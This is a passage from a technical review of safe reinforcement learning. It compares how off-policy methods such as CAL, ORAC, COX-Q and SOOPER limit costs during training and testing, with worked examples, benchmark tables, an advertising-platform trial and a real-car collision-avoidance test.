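A physical robot can do damage long before its training ends, so its operator cares about the training cost, which the robot incurs while it gathers data, as well as the test cost of the finished policy. An on-policy agent gathers data with the policy it is optimising, so a limit on that policy's cost covers both training and test. An off-policy agent can gather data with one policy, the *exploration policy*, while it optimises another, the *target policy*.

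The cost critic estimates only the cost that the target policy would incur, regardless of which policy filled the replay buffer. Any extra collisions caused by exploration are stored in the buffer as data but don't count against the limit on Q_c. Li and colleagues require the agent to stay within the same limit d during both data collection and testing, and note that off-policy methods don't do this automatically.

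Even plain SAC has this gap, because it explores with random actions but is usually tested with its mean action. Suppose the mean action takes Car past a hazard with 10 centimetres to spare, and noise shifts its path sideways with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The test cost is zero, but in training the robot enters the hazard on about 16% of its passes. Updating λ from measured training cost would account for these entries, but it would also make the target policy more cautious than the test limit requires.

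### Rejecting risky actions

In 2020, three groups tried to reduce failures during training by checking each action before the robot carried it out. Each group trained a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future failure, such as a fall, and ended the episode when a failure occurred.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) first trains the critic on an easier task where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator. On the real task, the agent samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4. With ordinary SAC, it fell about three times as often. In a cube-turning task with a robot hand, the method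 dropped the cube least often, but SAC performed the task better.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase stays below the threshold, assuming that the critic is exact, that its earlier data cover everything the robot will meet, and that a safe action is available in every safe state. They make these assumptions only for the analysis.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) replaces the easier task with a dataset of violations, which people can collect under supervision. When the critic's risk estimate for a proposed action is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers towards lower risk. The task policy's buffer records the proposed action instead of the executed one, so the task policy learns what its proposals lead to. The ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation,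 and 3 times better on a physical robot.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, need neither. They train the critic to overestimate the risk of actions that are missing from the buffer, with the kind of added loss term described earlier for cost. An action passes if its estimated risk is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V),

where χ is the permitted failure probability per episode and V is the failure rate in the previous round. With χ = 0.03, V = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, ε is 0.0001. That is extremely strict, because the derivation applies this allowance to the increase in risk over the policy's average action, while the rule applies it to the whole estimate. In practice the agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, whether or not any of them passes. Choosing the lowest of so many estimates also favours actions whose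 risk the critic underestimates, which the deliberate overestimate has to offset.

The method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, but failures occurred even with χ = 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The average failure rate fell below the threshold after about 500 episodes.

### Exploring in a chosen direction

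Rejecting actions limits exploration without directing it. Optimistic actor-critic (OAC) directs exploration, but it was developed for tasks without a cost. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method, identifies two weaknesses in how SAC explores. First, SAC trains its actor on the lower of two reward estimates, so the policy can settle on a false peak in that estimate and stop trying the actions that would expose the error. Second, SAC samples actions from a bell curve, equally on both sides of the mean, although earlier policies have usually explored one side already.

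OAC uses an optimistic estimate for exploration only:

Q_UB = m + βs,

where m is the mean of the two reward critics, s is half the gap between them and β sets the degree of optimism. The agent shifts its mean action from μ_T to μ_E in the direction that raises Q_UB, and keeps the spread of the bell curve unchanged.

The length of the shift comes from a bound δ on the KL divergence between the exploration and target policies. If two bell curves have the same covariance matrix Σ and their means differ by Δ, their divergence is ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. Near μ_T, a shift of Δ raises the optimistic estimate by about gᵀΔ, where g is the gradient of Q_UB with respect to the action. The largest gain within the bound comes from

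μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg).

The factor √(2δ) is the length of the shift in standard deviations. With δ = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on each wheel force, the shift is 0.2 long. The agent recomputes the shift at every step with almost no extra computing time. The bound keeps the buffer's data close to the target policy and makes disastrous actions less likely, but the formula has no cost term.

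### ORAC: high possible reward, low possible cost

McCarthy and colleagues add cost to the formula in ORAC, which builds on WCSAC and its estimate of the costly tail. ORAC shifts the mean action along the gradient of

Q_r,UB − λ̄ Q_c,LB, with λ̄ = max(0, λ + Q_c,LB − d′).

Q_c,LB is an optimistic estimate of the tail cost. It equals the average of several critics' estimates minus a multiple of their spread. With λ = 0.5 and a discounted limit d′ of 2.5, an optimistic cost of 1.5 gives λ̄ = 0, so the agent explores for reward alone. An optimistic cost of 4 gives λ̄ = 2.

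CAL, the cautious method of Wu and colleagues, adds the critics' disagreement to the cost estimate, while ORAC subtracts it during exploration. In the earlier example, where four critics' estimates averaged 2.3, CAL's bound was 2.53, just above the limit. ORAC's bound with a multiple of 1 would be 1.84, which is below the limit. ORAC therefore explores actions whose cost is uncertain. This is the quickest way to learn their cost, but the agent may incur that cost in the process.

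The benefit was clearest in the maze with the hidden guard, where a risk-averse agent should take the long route. With a 15% chance of a guard, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. With a 10% chance, ORAC found it in eight and WCSAC in three. In its failed runs, WCSAC took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that it overestimated the cost of the long route and never tried that route enough to correct the error.

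On PointButton1, with a cost limit of 10 on the worse half of episodes, ORAC's cost on those episodes was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9, with almost the same return (13.9 for ORAC and 14.2 for WCSAC). When the limit applied to the worst quarter, both exceeded it, ORAC by more (12.7 against 11.4). In a simulation of a building with power cuts, both met the limit of 720 on the worst 5% of episodes, and ORAC had the higher return, −1,299 against −1,418.

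All these figures come from test runs. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and is meant to produce a policy that is safe at deployment.

### How COX-Q limits the shift

Li and colleagues presented COX-Q in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. COX-Q keeps OAC's formula but controls the direction and length of the shift. It uses three gradients at μ_T: g_r of the optimistic reward estimate, g_c of the optimistic cost estimate and g_m of the mean cost estimate.

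**Direction.** Where the mean cost estimate is within the limit, the agent follows g_r alone. (The pseudocode keeps a cost term there, in conflict with the text.) Where the estimate is above the limit, the agent starts from g = g_r − λg_c and checks that moving along g would neither lower the estimated reward nor raise the estimated cost:

g_rᵀΣg ≥ 0 and g_cᵀΣg ≤ 0.

If g fails one of these conditions, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest direction that satisfies both. The original g can't fail both at once, because gᵀΣg, a squared length, would then be negative.

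Suppose a hazard lies ahead of Car on the left and the goal is behind it. More force on the left wheel turns the robot away from the hazard, so g_c = (−2, 1) for the left and right wheels, while g_r = (−1, 3) points towards the goal. Both forces have a spread of 0.2, so ordinary dot products are enough for the check. With λ = 0.5,

g = (−1, 3) − 0.5 × (−2, 1) = (0, 2.5).

Its product with g_r is 7.5, which is fine, but its product with g_c is 2.5, so this direction would raise the cost. Subtracting the part of g that lies along g_c gives

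(0, 2.5) − (2.5/5) × (−2, 1) = (1, 2).

The product with g_c is now 0 and the product with g_r is 5. The robot tries more force on both wheels instead of turning left into the hazard.

The projection also limits how much the multiplier λ can change the exploration direction. In this example, any λ from 0 to 1 gives the direction (1, 2), and any λ of 2 or more gives (3, 1), so oscillation or windup in λ can only move the direction between these two.

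**Length.** The agent then caps the shift so that the mean cost estimate does not pass the limit. Suppose Car is in a state where the estimate is 2.4 and the limit is 2.5, so that 0.1 of the budget remains. The estimate is within the limit, so the direction is g_r = (−1, 3). With δ = 0.5, the full shift is (−0.063, 0.190). If g_m = (−2, 1), it would raise the estimated cost by

2 × 0.063 + 0.190 = 0.316.

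The cap shortens the shift to 0.1/0.316, or about 32%, of its full length. The shortened shift is (−0.02, 0.06), which raises the estimate by exactly 0.1.

Above the limit, no budget remains, so the agent takes the full shift if it lowers the mean cost estimate and otherwise stays at μ_T. In the earlier state, the direction (1, 2) leaves the optimistic cost unchanged. If the gradient of the mean cost is (−2.2, 1), the mean cost falls slightly and the agent takes the full shift. If the gradient is (−1.8, 1), the mean cost rises slightly and the agent does not shift. A small difference between the critics' estimates can therefore determine whether the agent explores.

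The cap's weakness is that it considers each deviation separately. Q_c estimates the discounted cost of taking one unusual action and then following the target policy, but the exploration policy deviates at every step. If each step added 0.1 to a discounted cost of 2.4 at γ = 0.99, the total would be 2.4 + 0.1/0.01 = 12.4, almost five times the limit. The projection by Chow and colleagues spreads the remaining budget over time, so it would allow only 0.001 per action in this example.

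The third control, the KL bound δ, can catch such an excess because it uses measured cost. The agent averages the cost of recent transitions in the buffer, shrinks δ when the average is above the limit, and lets it grow again when the average is below. The printed formula has the opposite sign and would shrink δ when the agent is within the limit, so a reimplementation should follow the written description instead. The limit must also be converted to a cost per step for this comparison, such as 0.025 for a limit of 10 in 400 steps.

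### Locomotion and navigation

On four velocity-limited robots, with ten runs per method, COX-Q's training cost stayed near or below the limit, especially in the middle and late phases. Each competing method exceeded the limit during training on at least one robot.

The ablation compares COX-Q with two versions that use the same quantile critics, one without optimistic exploration and one with ORAC's. On locomotion tasks, both COX-Q's and ORAC's exploration raised the training cost above that of the version without it, but COX-Q's controls kept the increase within the budget.

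The exploration strategy made little difference on the navigation tasks in the ablation. In the main comparison, COX-Q's training cost on the five navigation tasks settled below the limit after early violations. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on PointPush1, so the projection was rarely applied. Li and colleagues attribute the low conflict rate to the sparse obstacles, which leave most gradients near zero. Underestimated costs may also have lowered the rate, since the algorithm checks for conflicts only where the estimated cost is above the limit.

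### Driving

The traffic tasks were meant to produce more conflicts. Their cost limit is so strict that the estimated cost stays above it throughout training. Adjusting δ would therefore have shrunk it to zero and ended the optimistic exploration, so Li and colleagues switched the adjustment off. As a result, the experiment tests the projection and the all-or-nothing shift but provides little evidence about how the agent uses a remaining cost budget.

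Each agent trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test episodes per scenario. The entries show test collisions, test timeouts (the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds) and unsafe events in training. Unsafe events are collisions and leaving the road, counted after the first 5,120 steps. The ORAC variant uses COX-Q's critics, and PPO-PID is an on-policy agent with a PID multiplier.

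| Agent | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-PID | 331 / 0 / 3,697 | 183 / 0 / 4,969 | 195 / 0 / 5,513 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 / 2 / 1,570 | 33 / 0 / 1,755 | 55 / 0 / 1,965 |
| CAL | 186 / 1 / 1,544 | 23 / 1 / 739 | 36 / 17 / 1,675 |
| ORAC variant | 97 / 887 / 3,215 | 18 / 12 / 3,589 | 28 / 86 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 0 / 1,665 | 12 / 0 / 1,123 | 21 / 5 / 1,794 |

In overtaking, the ORAC variant had two fewer collisions than COX-Q, but it timed out in 887 of its 2,000 episodes. Among episodes that did not time out, its collision rate was 8.7%, compared with 5.0% for COX-Q. COX-Q also had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events in training than the ORAC variant, which supports the case for controlling the shift.

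CAL explores without any optimistic shift. COX-Q had more unsafe events than CAL during training in all three scenarios (8% more in overtaking, 7% more at the T-junction and 52% more at the intersection), but 42% to 48% fewer collisions in testing. An operator who trains in a simulator would easily accept that trade-off, but one who trains on public roads might not.

Every agent far exceeded the limit, which permits about two collisions in 2,000 episodes. Even at the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and left the road twice, seven times the limit. While training on overtaking, it had an unsafe event about every 76 seconds of simulated driving. Li and colleagues say overtaking is especially hard because the simulated cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

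Each agent was trained only once per scenario, with the same random seed, because training took so long. The 2,000 test episodes measure those particular policies well, but not how much the results would vary between training runs. A difference as small as 1,544 versus 1,665 unsafe events could easily be due to chance.

### Before the critic has seen a collision

All three of COX-Q's controls have the least effect at the start of training, when the agent has the least information about cost. A new cost critic's estimates start near zero, so the algorithm classifies every state as safe and follows the reward gradient without checking for a conflict with cost. The cap doesn't bind either, because the whole budget appears to remain and the critic's nearly flat estimates predict almost no added cost.

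Only δ responds to measured cost. Reducing it to zero removes the deliberate shift, but the agent still follows its target policy with the usual noise, and the actor has been learning from the same undertrained critic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration rule assumes accurate cost estimates and does not effectively control the training cost until the critics provide them.

A critic that rejects actions has the same difficulty, because it accepts every action when all its cost estimates are near zero. Better exploration can't fully solve this. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent whose only information about danger is a failure signal must fail a few times to learn from it.

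### Safety from the first episode

Methods that aim for safety from the first episode therefore use prior knowledge. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ATACOM, a framework that uses known dynamics and constraints to turn each action into a movement along the boundary of the permitted region or inside it. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) assumes a data-gathering policy that stays within a safe set of states. The policy can be poor at the task, but it must be random enough to explore the set. In practice, the method allows a small probability of leaving the set.

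Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy, the *prior*, which can come from a simulator or from old data. Their agent, SOOPER, also learns a model of the environment that reports its own uncertainty. At step t it may take its own action only if

C_t + γ^t Q_prior(s, a) < d,

where C_t is the discounted cost so far and Q_prior is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior. Otherwise the prior chooses the action. Suppose d is 2.5, γ is 0.99 and the robot has a discounted cost of 1.0 after 50 steps. An action with a pessimistic cost of 2.0 brings the total to 2.21, so the agent may take it. At a pessimistic cost of 3.0 the total is 2.82, and the prior takes over.

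The agent practises riskier behaviour inside the learned model. A practice run ends whenever the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of that policy's future reward. It therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode satisfies the constraint on expected discounted cost. They tested SOOPER on Safety Gym tasks and on physical hardware, and in the simulated comparisons it substantially outperformed competing methods on both safety and return.

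The proof requires a prior policy that is already safe, a model whose error bars contain the true values, and a very large penalty on uncertainty. For a state with four components, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1, γ = 0.99 and error bars scaled by 1, the formula gives a penalty weight of about 3,000. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 3 to the estimated cost of each step, and the prior policy would have to take over at the start of every episode. The theorem does not cover the much smaller weight that a usable agent needs.

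The guarantee also covers only cost discounted from the first step, so costs late in an episode barely count. A robot that avoided hazards for 500 steps could spend the rest of the episode inside them and still meet the limit.

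## How do off-policy methods compare with on-policy ones, in simulators and in use?

In 2019, Ray and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large comparison on Safety Gym. They tested PPO, TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO, all of which are on-policy, and included no off-policy constrained method. The Lagrangian versions beat CPO, which contradicted an earlier result. The researchers expected training to move from simulators into the real world because some things, such as how people interact with AI, are hard to simulate. An algorithm that needs fewer steps would be attractive there if it also met the cost limit.

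### One or three million steps against ten million

The OmniSafe library has since published results for both families on Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* covers agents trained for 10 million steps, and its *Off-Policy Algorithms* covers agents trained for 1 million steps, or 3 million on the harder tasks. Both report return and average episode cost, and they have eight tasks in common.

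| Task (off-policy steps) | SAC-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (1 million) | 1,897 / 5.7 | 1,944 / 63.3 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 3,042 / 19.5 |
| Half-cheetah (1 million) | 2,834 / 0.0 | 2,741 / 10.5 | 2,946 / 3.4 | 2,885 / 9.0 |
| Hopper (1 million) | 963 / 20.2 | 929 / 40.7 | 962 / 14.0 | 1,392 / 11.2 |
| Swimmer (1 million) | 11.0 / 22.7 | 15.6 / 13.3 | 64.7 / 28.0 | 81.2 / 22.2 |
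| Walker (1 million) | 2,676 / 30.7 | 2,996 / 22.5 | 2,982 / 13.5 | 3,207 / 15.0 |
| Humanoid (3 million) | 5,940 / 17.6 | 5,752 / 10.7 | 6,624 / 5.9 | 6,551 / 59.6 |
| CarGoal1 (3 million) | 10.8 / 22.7 | 7.3 / 33.8 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 27.0 / 26.8 |
| PointGoal1 (3 million) | 21.5 / 19.2 | 25.3 / 28.0 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 18.5 / 23.0 |

SAC-Lagrangian meets the average limit on seven of the eight tasks, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on six each, and TD3-Lagrangian on four. When DDPG and the PID versions are included, the six off-policy algorithms meet it in 31 of 48 cases (65%), and the four PPO and TRPO versions in 25 of 32 (78%). The gap is modest, and some results could easily cross the limit in a new set of runs. For example, SAC-Lagrangian's cost on CarGoal1 is 22.7, with a standard deviation of 28.9.

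The off-policy agents are more clearly behind on return. SAC-Lagrangian gets at least 80% of PPO-Lagrangian's return on six tasks, but it beats TRPO-Lagrangian only on PointGoal1. Its poor return on the swimmer is partly due to SAC itself, since without a cost limit SAC scored 46 there and PPO 120.

These tables omit the cost accumulated during training, but the step counts allow a rough comparison. As calculated earlier, an on-policy agent exactly at the limit accumulates a cost of 250,000 over 10 million steps. An off-policy agent would need an average episode cost of 83 to accumulate as much in 3 million steps, or 250 in 1 million. Even over 3 million steps, it could therefore average three times the limit and still accumulate less cost in total. An operator who wants the fewest accidents overall would prefer the off-policy agent, but it would be unusable where the limit must be met in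 every period.

Off-policy methods save less data when cost is hard to estimate. OmniSafe extended the off-policy runs on the Goal and Circle tasks to 3 million steps because the critics needed more data in such random environments. It also extended the humanoid runs, since the agents had met the cost limit after a million steps, apparently because they had not yet learned to run.

The off-policy tables also omit the Button tasks and the level-2 Goal tasks, where on-policy methods perform worst. On those six tasks in OmniSafe, TRPO-Lagrangian's returns are between −1.7 and 6.9, while those of TRPO without a cost limit are between 20.5 and 32.2.

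### Equal numbers of steps

Whether on-policy or off-policy methods look better can depend on the length of training. Liu and colleagues trained CPO and CUP, both on-policy, for the same number of steps as their off-policy agents. On several tasks, the on-policy agents were still improving when training ended. In the simulated traffic tests described earlier, PPO with a PID multiplier had more than twice as many unsafe events during training as SAC-Lagrangian over the same 512,000 steps.

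Other comparisons show no off-policy advantage. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built for fast simulation, SAC and SAC-Lagrangian performed about as well as PPO and PPO-Lagrangian on four level-1 tasks. The benchmark also controlled how often the off-policy agents replayed each transition, because agents can learn different amounts from the same number of steps, so the result depends partly on how much replay it allowed. In the same work, a 500-million-step training run fitted on a single graphics processor. When a simulator is that fast, saving steps matters much less than it does on a robot.

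*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) uses planning problems from operations research instead of robots. TRPO-Lagrangian, an on-policy method, had the strongest overall results, and CPO and FOCOPS, also on-policy, were stable too. The off-policy methods DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian were less consistent in balancing reward against constraint violations. The paper suggests that replayed data may not match the current policy well enough to estimate costs reliably, the same weakness that appeared in the robot tasks.

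### CAL against five on-policy methods

Wu and colleagues provide much stronger evidence for data efficiency. Their off-policy method, CAL, combines a cautious cost estimate with a quadratic penalty. They compared it with five on-policy methods on five navigation tasks (PointButton1, PointButton2, CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1) and four tasks with velocity-limited robots. CAL trained for 100,000 to 500,000 steps, 10 to 50 times fewer than the 5 million used for each on-policy agent.

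CAL's return was comparable to the best on-policy method's on every task. IPO, a competitor that adds a penalty rising steeply near the limit, had a higher return than CAL on several navigation tasks but a clearly lower one on the velocity tasks. None of the five on-policy methods met the limit on all nine tasks.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that CAL causes far fewer violations during training than on-policy methods. Their plots for this comparison show only test return and test cost, and the paper does not state how many runs were used. The conclusion is still plausible, because an on-policy agent's training cost is close to its test cost and the on-policy agents trained for millions of steps. Wu and colleagues measured training cost directly only against three off-policy competitors (WCSAC, CVPO and SAC with a PID multiplier), with six runs per method, and CAL did best there as well.

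CAL needs less data but not less computation, because it makes many updates per step. Wu and colleagues also chose the penalty coefficient ρ separately for some tasks, but ran most of the competing methods with the default settings of their published code.

### CAL as a baseline

CAL did less well when other researchers tested it. In *COP-Q* (2026), CAL's cost on the velocity-limited tasks fell almost to zero, but its return was substantially lower than that of the paper's own method. A version of SAC-Lagrangian with cautious cost critics had the same problem. The paper attributes this to making the reward and cost estimates cautious independently of each other. COP-Q instead accounts for how the errors in the two estimates vary together.

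Li and colleagues, using ten runs per method, also found that CAL learned more slowly than their COX-Q agent on the velocity tasks. On the navigation tasks, COX-Q's returns matched or exceeded those of CAL and the other off-policy methods, with the clearest lead on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. On the humanoid, none of the competing agents learned to walk fast enough to reach the speed limit, so their near-zero cost is not evidence of safety.

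Their test was not a replication, though, because they made fewer updates per step and used a sparser cost signal. Their appendix also gives ρ = 10 for all tasks, including the ant and the humanoid, where Wu and colleagues used much larger values. The results therefore don't refute the original ones, but they suggest that CAL needs retuning when the cost signal changes, a problem that anyone applying it to a new robot will also face.

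The two papers' results also differ for on-policy methods. In Li and colleagues' navigation experiments, the on-policy agents kept to the limit but earned much lower returns than the off-policy agents. Two of the four methods, CUP and RCPO, were also in Wu and colleagues' comparison, where every on-policy method broke the limit on at least one task.

### Why scores from different papers do not line up

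Published scores for SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 vary widely. Its return and cost are 21.5 and 19.2 in OmniSafe, 20.6 and 21.3 in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, and 25.4 and 48 in Tetteh and Fleming's test. McCarthy and colleagues report a return of 35.1, but with episodes of 400 steps. Costs can differ greatly even with the same algorithm, task and limit. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on CarButton1 is 55.5 in OmniSafe and 11.87 in the results of Ji and colleagues, so it exceeds the limit only in OmniSafe.

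Most papers use a cost limit of 25 per episode, but *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* trains against a discounted cost threshold of 0.1. A very cautious agent leaves most of a limit of 25 unused and so earns less reward than its rivals, but it might be the only agent that meets a threshold near zero.

To speed up learning, Wu and colleagues adopted changes that CVPO's developers had made to Safety Gym. According to Li and colleagues, these changes include longer time steps, so CAL's 200,000 steps on PointButton2 correspond to 500,000 ordinary ones. Compared with OmniSafe's 10 million steps, that is a 20-fold reduction rather than a 50-fold one. Such changes are not always documented. ORAC's code was unavailable, so Li and colleagues inferred from its returns that it probably used the same modification.

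Li and colleagues ran their velocity tasks in Brax, which simulates many robots in parallel on a GPU, while Wu and colleagues used MuJoCo. The speed thresholds are the same as in Safety-Gymnasium, but a different physics engine can change how easily a robot learns to run.

Wu and colleagues used 10 updates per step for the humanoid, 40 for the half-cheetah and 20 for the other tasks. Making many updates per step helps an agent look better when results are plotted against environment steps, but worse when they are plotted against computing time.

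Tetteh and Fleming switched off the policy's randomness before testing, but the costs recorded during training include its effects. The same trained network can have quite different costs with and without this randomness, as in the earlier example of Car passing close to a hazard.

Returns and costs depend partly on what each algorithm is designed to do. Wu and colleagues ran WCSAC with α = 0.1, a setting that aims to keep the worst tenth of outcomes within a limit that the other agents applied to the average, so a lower return is expected. OmniSafe includes versions of PPO and TRPO that end an episode early for safety. On most of the harder navigation tasks, their average cost is exactly 25.00 with no variation, because the episode stops when the cost budget runs out. This average is therefore a poor guide to how the policy would behave if the episode continued.

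Using one codebase for all methods removes some of these differences, but a carefully tuned method still has an advantage. Average costs also hide episodes with very high costs, as the tests of tail risk showed.

### Four weeks of advertising

Wu and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Chinese company Meituan, also tested CAL on a commercial advertising platform, where an automated bidder buys slots for advertisers. Each advertiser sets a maximum payment and a target return on investment, the revenue its advertisements should bring in relative to what it pays. The goal is to maximise total payments to the platform while meeting every advertiser's target.

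The policy controls one continuous number, a weight k between 0.5 and 1.5, in the formula

bid = k × (predicted click rate × predicted conversion rate × predicted sales value) / target return.

The trial covered 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. Each week, the platform collected 51.2 million bidding records with fixed policies, and the algorithms could update the policies only once, using stored data. Advertisers switched between policies from different algorithms so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison. The entries show total payments, rounded and on a scale altered for confidentiality, and how often the policies missed the target return.

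| Algorithm | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 656 / 30.55% | 373 / 23.04% | 209 / 18.15% | 226 / 17.26% |
| CUP | 433 / 31.86% | 117 / 22.63% | 59 / 20.88% | 96 / 19.50% |
| CVPO | 374 / 31.66% | 92 / 23.44% | 25 / 21.38% | 51 / 20.52% |
| SAC with PID | 368 / 32.30% | 105 / 25.77% | 30 / 23.12% | 58 / 23.07% |
| WCSAC | 270 / 30.43% | 96 / 25.51% | 0 / 22.57% | 26 / 22.70% |

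CAL brought in the highest payments every week. It also had the lowest violation rate in the last two weeks, but it still missed the target in 18.15% and 17.26% of cases, which is far from reliable compliance. Violation rates fell for every algorithm, by 8 to 13 percentage points. CAL's fell the most, but much of the improvement may have come from something the algorithms shared, such as more data or a change in the market.

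The payments are harder to interpret. WCSAC's total of 0 in week 3 is probably the bottom of the altered scale, since a policy that bought nothing could hardly have a violation rate of 22.57%. If so, the totals can be used to rank the methods but not to tell whether CAL earned, say, twice as much as CUP. The paper also gives no error bars and no results for the platform's previous bidding system.

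CUP, the only on-policy method in the trial, had the second-highest payments each week and the second-lowest violation rate in the last two weeks. Three of the four off-policy methods did worse than CUP, even though the algorithms had to learn from records gathered by older policies, which should have favored off-policy methods because they can reuse such data.

### Robots and cars

In 2020, Sehoon Ha and colleagues used a constrained version of SAC to train Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, directly in the real world. It learned to walk on flat ground, a soft mattress and a doormat with little human help. Recovery RL and SOOPER, whose physical tests were described earlier, also try to limit failures during training. More often, researchers train in a simulator, as in the heat-pump study, and some then transfer the finished policy to a machine.

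*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) used a production car, a Changan Deepal SL03. The researchers recorded five professional drivers making more than 300 emergency manoeuvres around an obstacle, then trained a network on the recordings to estimate the worst future safety violation, covering both collisions and skidding. The cost is zero when this estimate is zero or negative, and rises to 1 as the estimate increases. SAC with a PID multiplier then learned to steer in simulation, with a limit of 1.0 on the discounted cost.

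In simulated tests over ten random seeds, the agent avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane every time. With an ordinary multiplier, it succeeded 90% of the time, which may be a difference of a single run. When the cost measured only present danger instead of future danger, it succeeded 70% of the time. None of the three versions had a collision.

On the test track, the car approached the obstacle at about 15 metres per second on a slippery surface, with its electronic stability control switched off. The researchers compared the learned policy with a conventional controller that plans a path and repeatedly optimises the steering to follow it.

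| Measurement | Learned policy | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Peak sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Peak rate of turn | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Peak steering angle | 4.96° | 11.25° |
| Worst estimated safety value (negative is safe) | −0.031 | −0.022 |

The learned policy steered more gently and kept the car more stable than the conventional controller did. However, the figures come from a single case, and the conventional controller did not use reinforcement learning, so the test does not compare off-policy with on-policy training. It also provides little evidence about the cost limit, because the worst safety value was negative for both controllers, meaning both completed the manoeuvre at zero cost.
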